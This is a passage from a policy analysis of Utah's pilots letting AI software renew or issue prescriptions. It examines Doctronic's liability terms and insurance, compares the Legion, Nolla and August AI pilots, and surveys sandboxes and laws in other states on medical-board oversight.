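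He might argue under malpractice law that no competent clinician would have ignored his stomach trouble, or under product law that Doctronic could easily have added a question about ulcers. The product claim would let him focus on the software without treating it as a doctor. But he would first have to persuade the court that the software is a product, and courts have often treated software as a service or as information. That may be changing, since a federal judge in Florida let product claims go ahead in 2025 against the company behind the chatbot Character.AI.

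The choice also affects procedure and money. Malpractice claimants in Utah ordinarily have to take their case to a nonbinding hearing panel, which DOPL organizes, before they can sue. Utah also caps damages for pain and suffering at $450,000 in most malpractice cases, but a product claim might avoid that cap.

In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello said it is unclear whether the company behind an AI will bear the responsibility that a doctor who signs a prescription normally does. Mello is a Stanford health policy scholar and a member of the state's health care AI advisory group. She said courts "have not worked that out," mainly because few such claims have reached them. She added that the first test case may take a while because most of the pilot's medicines are low risk. In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah listed liability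 among the policy questions it still had to examine.

In its May memorandum, the AI office wrote that Doctronic was in practice exercising the kind of clinical judgment that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. That statement would help a patient who wanted to hold the company to a doctor's standard, though a court would not have to agree with the office.

### What Doctronic's terms used to say

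The state's contract does not take away any of patients' legal remedies, but it also does not stop Doctronic from limiting them in its user agreement, which the company had tried to do.

Before the pilot, Doctronic (2024) warned users in its terms that the service was "frequently incorrect" and barred anyone without a primary care physician from using it. When the AI office reviewed the terms in spring 2026, it found several provisions that a court might read as limiting the company's duty of care.

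| Subject | Terms the office reviewed | What the office proposed | Terms in late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malpractice | The company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" | Delete the clause and do not replace it | No such clause for renewals |
| Doctor-patient relationship | None | Delete this denial for renewals | The patient has a relationship with the named physician |
| Maximum damages | $200 or six months of fees, whichever is greater | Do not apply this cap to renewals | The limits of the applicable insurance |

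At $4 per renewal, a patient would have needed more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above $200. Treatment for a serious bleed can cost a hundred times that amount. Courts often refuse to enforce advance waivers of liability for medical care, so the old terms might not have been enforceable, but they could have discouraged patients from suing.

Doctronic fairly quickly revised its *Terms of Service*, which by late June no longer applied the malpractice denial or the $200 cap to Utah renewals. However, the old terms were still posted in early May, about five months after the service went live, so someone who renewed a prescription in February and never came back might still be subject to them. Doctronic could remove the doubt by promising not to rely on the old terms in any claim about a renewal.

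The current terms are much better for patients but don't fully meet the office's request. The office wanted the damages cap removed for renewals, but Doctronic only raised it. Doctronic also still excludes indirect, consequential and punitive damages "to the extent not prohibited by law," which appears to cover renewals. The company could try to use this exclusion against a claim for lost wages, for example.

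Users must also reimburse the company for some legal claims and costs that arise from their own conduct. For renewals, this applies only if the claim arises from a serious breach of the terms or from information the user knew was false or materially incomplete. Frank's vague answer probably wouldn't qualify, but a patient who hid an ulcer to get the tablets could have to pay.

Most disputes with Doctronic must go to private arbitration, where there is no jury and patients cannot bring a class action. A user can opt out by writing to an address in San Francisco within 30 days of registering or accepting the terms. If Frank registered on the day he requested his renewal, he would have about 20 days left to opt out when he started bleeding, and he might spend some of them in the hospital. Utah law restricts arbitration agreements between patients and health care providers, but it is unclear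 whether those limits would help him, partly because federal arbitration law may override them.

The arbitration clause covers disputes between the user and the company and does not mention the physicians. Frank might therefore have to pursue Doctronic in arbitration and the doctor in court. Doctronic and the doctor could each blame the other, and Frank could lose part of his compensation if the arbitrator and the jury disagreed about who was more at fault.

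### The malpractice policy

Doctronic told Marketplace that it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for AI. Such a policy is useful because ordinary malpractice insurance covers the mistakes of licensed people, and an insurer might dispute a claim about a decision that software made alone. But neither the company nor the state appears to have published the policy, the insurer's name, the amount of coverage or the exclusions.

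The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that companies in its clinical pilots must carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks, or insure themselves, before they enroll any patients. It also says their contracts forbid them to broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Neither requirement appears in Doctronic's published contract or in the FAQ's list of later changes to it. The office may have imposed them separately, since the contract lets it require additional safeguards.

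The coverage limits are especially important because Doctronic's terms now tie its maximum liability to them. Many American doctors carry policies that pay up to $1 million per claim and $3 million per year. That is often enough for one doctor, whose mistakes usually affect one patient at a time, but a software flaw can affect many. If the software failed to ask a necessary question and ten patients were injured as a result, each losing $500,000, their claims would total $5 million. With a $3 million limit, Doctronic could argue that it owed them no more than that, even if it was clearly at fault. It is unclear what the limit would be if the company insured itself instead.

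Many malpractice policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, unless the holder buys an extension. Patients in Utah generally have two years to sue after discovering an injury, so some could sue long after the pilot ends. The state could answer most of these questions by publishing the limits, exclusions and duration of the pilot's policy.

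## How do other AI prescribing programs and state laws arrange medical oversight?

Utah's later pilots follow the same plan as Doctronic's. Doctors approve each of the software's decisions at first, and once it has performed well, they check its decisions afterwards instead. The state has published firmer conditions for the newer companies, and it consulted members of the medical board before the most recent prescribing pilot started, but the board still can't stop any of the pilots. A few other states have created regulatory sandboxes or considered licensing medical AI, and others have passed laws limiting what AI may do in psychotherapy.

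### Legion Health's psychiatric renewals

In March 2026, Utah signed an agreement with Legion Health, a mental health company. Legion's AI may renew maintenance medicines such as common antidepressants, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's summary of the terms. The AI may not start a drug, change a dose, or renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics.

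Legion also requires patients to be stable, to have a treatment plan with a licensed psychiatrist and to have had no psychiatric hospital stay in the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. The software must hand a case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* also lists worsening symptoms and mismatched identities or prescriptions.

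These rules address the risk that a patient on an antidepressant turns out to have bipolar disorder. The AI office recognized this risk in Doctronic's pilot but proposed no special safeguards for it. Doctronic's formulary also includes antidepressants, and the company does not appear to have a published rule about past hospital stays. Someone who left a psychiatric ward six months ago could therefore be ineligible for Legion's service but still ask Doctronic to renew the same medicine.

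The state justifies the Legion pilot partly by citing a shortage of mental health care that affects up to 500,000 Utah residents. But people without a psychiatrist can't use the service, so it could help them only if psychiatrists spent the time they saved on new patients.

Legion's agreement, unlike Doctronic's published contract, sets a minimum rate at which the software's decisions must match physicians' decisions. Physicians review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go to the pharmacy, and the software must match them in more than 98% of cases, which allows at most four disagreements. Physicians review the next 1,000 requests afterwards, and the rate must be above 99%, which allows at most nine. After that, physicians check a random sample each month.

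Doctronic would have failed this test. Its early agreement rate of 91% would mean 22 or 23 disagreements in 250, and even the 97% figure that includes second opinions would mean seven or eight.

Legion's standard may be too strict, however. Boyd told the medical board that doctors agreed with Doctronic's software about as often as they agreed with each other. If two careful doctors disagree about more than 2% of renewals, even a very good program would struggle to pass. Legion's patients are more uniform, so its doctors may disagree less. But Legion could pass by counting only serious disagreements, and the state's summary doesn't define the term.

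The board does not appear to have reviewed Legion's terms before the state signed them. The AI office's FAQ describes a four-step review for "any clinical AI pilot" that includes the board's working group, but that group did not exist when the state approved Doctronic and Legion.

### Nolla Health's acne prescriptions

Utah announced three more health pilots in early October. They could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026). One of them, Expect Fitness, designs pelvic floor exercises and doesn't prescribe medicines.

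Software from Nolla Health, a New York City company, goes further than Doctronic's because it diagnoses a condition and issues the first prescription. Adults pay $4.99 a month, verify their identity, answer a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) reports that the software then scores the severity of their acne and can choose from eight approved topical treatments.

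Nolla's first prescriptions for acne are probably no riskier than Doctronic's renewals. Nolla's chief executive said the side effects of the eight medicines are limited to irritated or dry skin, while a mistaken renewal of a blood thinner can cause fatal bleeding. Acne is also visible in a photo, so Nolla's software, unlike Doctronic's, has some direct evidence of the patient's condition. Nolla still relies on patients to report some things, such as pregnancy, which makes them ineligible. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also excludes minors and people with severe acne, and bars the software from ordering oral medicines.

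The pilot has three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before it goes out. This lasts at least four weeks.
2. Until the pilot reaches 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case at least weekly. This lasts at least eight weeks.
3. After that, a physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month and every case with a side effect or an escalation.

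To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The AI office's FAQ describes a slightly different test that requires no missed safety exclusions "across hundreds of cases." One hundred patients seem too few to provide hundreds of cases unless the office counts follow-up decisions.

Having two doctors judge every case corrects a flaw in Doctronic's early figures, which included second opinions only on disputed renewals. But the two doctors may not be independent of Nolla, even if they are independent of each other. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, is one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, ASCO AI in Oncology reported.

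Before its pilot started, Nolla also had evidence about the task its software would perform. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports Fadul's statement that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases, and Nolla says clinicians agreed with over 96% of the software's treatment recommendations in real cases. Both figures come from the company. Doctronic's urgent-care study, by contrast, concerned a different task from the one its software performs in its pilot.

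Nolla also faces stricter rules than Doctronic when a patient is harmed. Nolla must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours. The report triggers an immediate pause, and a physician must again approve every prescription. Doctronic's published contract sets no deadline for reporting harm and has no automatic return to physician approval.

Nolla may have more difficulty under federal law because its software analyzes skin images. That probably rules out the FDA's exemption for programs that advise doctors, even while doctors approve each prescription. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether the software is a medical device and whether it had FDA permission.

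### Did the board have a say this time?

Boyd told KSL that members of the medical licensing board helped develop the Nolla pilot. The company also worked with the board before launch, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. Under the process described in the AI office's FAQ, outside clinicians first review a company's proposal. The office then presents it to the board's working group, which comments on the risks and treatment rules, and the company revises it.

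This is a change from January, when board members learned about Doctronic from the news. But both accounts come from the state and the company, which don't claim that the board endorsed the pilot or voted on it. The office calls the licensing boards' role "substantial" and says the medical board is well placed to notice weak oversight in a pilot.

August AI, a health companion app, had permission to renew prescriptions but had not started by October 8. The AI office applies the same general rules to it as to Doctronic and Legion, including that a physician must approve every renewal in the first phase. The working group already existed when the state announced this pilot, so under the office's process the group should have seen the proposal.

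### What are the two health systems doing?

In October, the AI office signed contracts with Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, two of the state's largest health systems, to test AI tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Bruce (2026) also reported the signings in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*. The two health systems are most likely evaluators rather than new prescribers. The headline of Stevens (2026), *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, supports this reading, and the AI office says that academic health organizations and technical auditors will check companies' claims.

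Hospitals could help reviewers find what Doctronic's software has missed. Intermountain and the university hold laboratory results, hospital notes and diagnoses for many Utah patients, and could compare the software's decisions with the patients' full records.

The current plan may not allow this. The AI office says evaluators will review decision logs with personal details removed, which makes it hard to match a renewal to a patient's chart. The state could ask patients for permission to link the two, even if only for a sample.

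The health systems are independent of the companies they evaluate, but they have their own interests, since they may lose visits to a cheap online service or want to buy similar software. The State of Utah also lists an Intermountain clinician and two University of Utah researchers among the AI office's health care advisers, so people from the same institution could advise on a pilot and later help evaluate it. The state could manage these potential conflicts by publishing the contracts and each evaluator's ties.

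### Sandboxes in Texas, Wyoming and elsewhere

When Utah announced the Doctronic pilot in January, the Utah Department of Commerce noted that Arizona and Texas had created AI sandboxes and that Wyoming was preparing one. By July, Perrone reported that Texas and Wyoming were waiving rules for AI. He did not name a company prescribing under either program.

Texas could give its medical board more power than Utah does. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, lets companies test AI for up to 36 months without a license they would otherwise need. The state's Department of Information Resources runs the program, but a company also needs approval from the agency that would normally regulate it. For prescribing, that would presumably be the Texas Medical Board, which licenses and disciplines doctors itself. The board could therefore block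 a test from starting. During a test, the board could recommend removing a company whose system posed an undue risk to the public, but the department would decide.

In Utah, the corresponding approval comes from DOPL, which the medical board only advises. So although both states require the regulating agency to agree, doctors have a veto only in the other state.

No company has yet publicly tested this reading of the Texas law. Hooper Lundy considers authority over clinical AI unsettled in Texas, Arizona and Delaware, and thinks agencies there may clash as Utah's did. David Nau, the pharmacy professor, told Drug Topics he hoped medical and pharmacy boards in other states would help write the rules before AI started prescribing independently. Perrone expects Doctronic and similar companies to expand across states with different rules. If so, they will have a reason to start where approval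 is easiest.

### Bills to license medical AI

Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services. According to Perrone, many of the bills follow the Cicero Institute's template. A license would make AI prescribing an ordinary legal activity rather than a temporary exception.

In July, Perrone described the bills as introduced, not passed. Bills in Idaho expire at the end of each annual session, normally in the spring. Bills in Iowa can carry over from the first year of a two-year legislature to the second, but 2026 was the second year. Supporters of any bill that did not pass will have to introduce it again in January 2027.

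The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses, publishes a similar model bill, the *Clinical AI Services Act*. It is unclear whether the bill and the Cicero template share an origin. The act covers software that analyzes a particular patient's case, but software is not covered merely because it advises a clinician who keeps full authority and responsibility for the decision. Doctronic's software might therefore fall outside the act in Phase One and come under it in Phase Two, when the doctor no longer decides first.

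ALEC's act would also create an Advisory Board of Autonomous Clinical Practice inside the state's licensing division. A specialized board could know more about software than a medical board does. But if it can only advise, the licensing division could reject its advice, much as Utah's officials declined the medical board's request. Legislators would have to decide whether the existing medical board keeps any role.

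For critics of AI prescribing, one advantage of a license over a waiver would be that an agency could suspend the license through a public procedure, as it can a doctor's.

### States that want a human in charge

Some states have instead restricted AI, mainly in mental health care. A 2025 Illinois law bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy with clients, and requires a licensed professional to approve any treatment plan that AI drafts. Colorado's limits on AI in psychotherapy took effect on June 3, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Behavioral Health Law Ledger* (2026).

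California considered a similar bill, SB 903. As amended in April, it would let companies offer psychotherapy, including through AI, only if a licensed professional conducted it. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) recommended supporting the bill if the legislature amended it further. The bill's sponsors included associations of psychologists and family therapists. This fits the Cicero Institute's claim that professionals want to protect their work, but therapists are also likely to know how an unsupervised chatbot could harm a patient.

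Other laws are narrower. Tennessee and Idaho bar chatbots from presenting themselves as qualified mental health professionals, and Utah allows mental health chatbots that disclose what they are, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*. Idaho's law is compatible with its licensing bill, since a state can penalize false claims that software is licensed and still create a license for it.

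None of these laws is about renewing prescriptions. States hardly need a special ban on that, because their ordinary licensing laws already reserve prescribing for licensed people. Texas, which perhaps gives a medical board the strongest role in its sandbox of any state, also requires human review outside the sandbox. Since September 2025, doctors there who use AI to help with diagnosis or treatment must review the records it creates.

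### Which designs would have satisfied Utah's board?

| Program or law | What the AI may decide | When a clinician reviews it | Who can stop it | Medical board's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewals of about 190 medicines | Beforehand at first, later afterwards or by sample | AI office | Learned of it after launch |
| Legion Health | Renewals of some psychiatric medicines | First 250 requests beforehand, next 1,000 afterwards, then a sample | AI office | No known part before signing |
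| Nolla Health | Diagnosis and first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne | First 100 patients beforehand, up to 500 afterwards, then a sample | AI office; severe harm triggers a pause | Members consulted before launch |
| August AI | Renewals from its own list | Beforehand in the first phase | AI office | Working group should have commented |
| Texas sandbox | Depends on the approved test | Depends on the approved test | Department of Information Resources | Would probably have to approve a prescribing test |
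| Illinois therapy law | No therapeutic decisions | Before any treatment plan is used | State licensing department | None; the law covers therapy |

The Utah board's main demands in its April letter were that a licensed practitioner handle each renewal and that people with medical backgrounds review proposed programs before they start.

Nolla's process would have met much of the second demand. If the state had used it for Doctronic, board members could have questioned flecainide and the blood thinners before any patient requested them. The board might still have opposed the launch, but its members could not have complained that they heard about it from reporters.

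The first demand is harder to meet. Legion's narrow eligibility rules and high pass marks might reassure members who worry mainly about missed side effects or unstable patients, but not a member who thinks only a clinician should make the decision, because Legion's software can also eventually act before a clinician does. To satisfy that member, Utah would need a rule like Illinois's, which would in effect keep Doctronic in Phase One permanently. Doctronic's software could still save time by collecting the patient's history, but a doctor would have to read every case, so the company could not expand as much as Oskowitz hopes.

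Two of the long-term models in Boyd's slides fall between these positions. In one, a collaborating physician would oversee the AI, and the board's reaction would probably depend on how many patients each physician was responsible for. The other is a clinical trial framework, which would use evidence from structured, monitored trials. Medical trials normally need approval from an ethics committee, which can suspend a study if patients are at risk. If Utah included such a committee, people outside the AI office could halt a test, which the board could not do in April.
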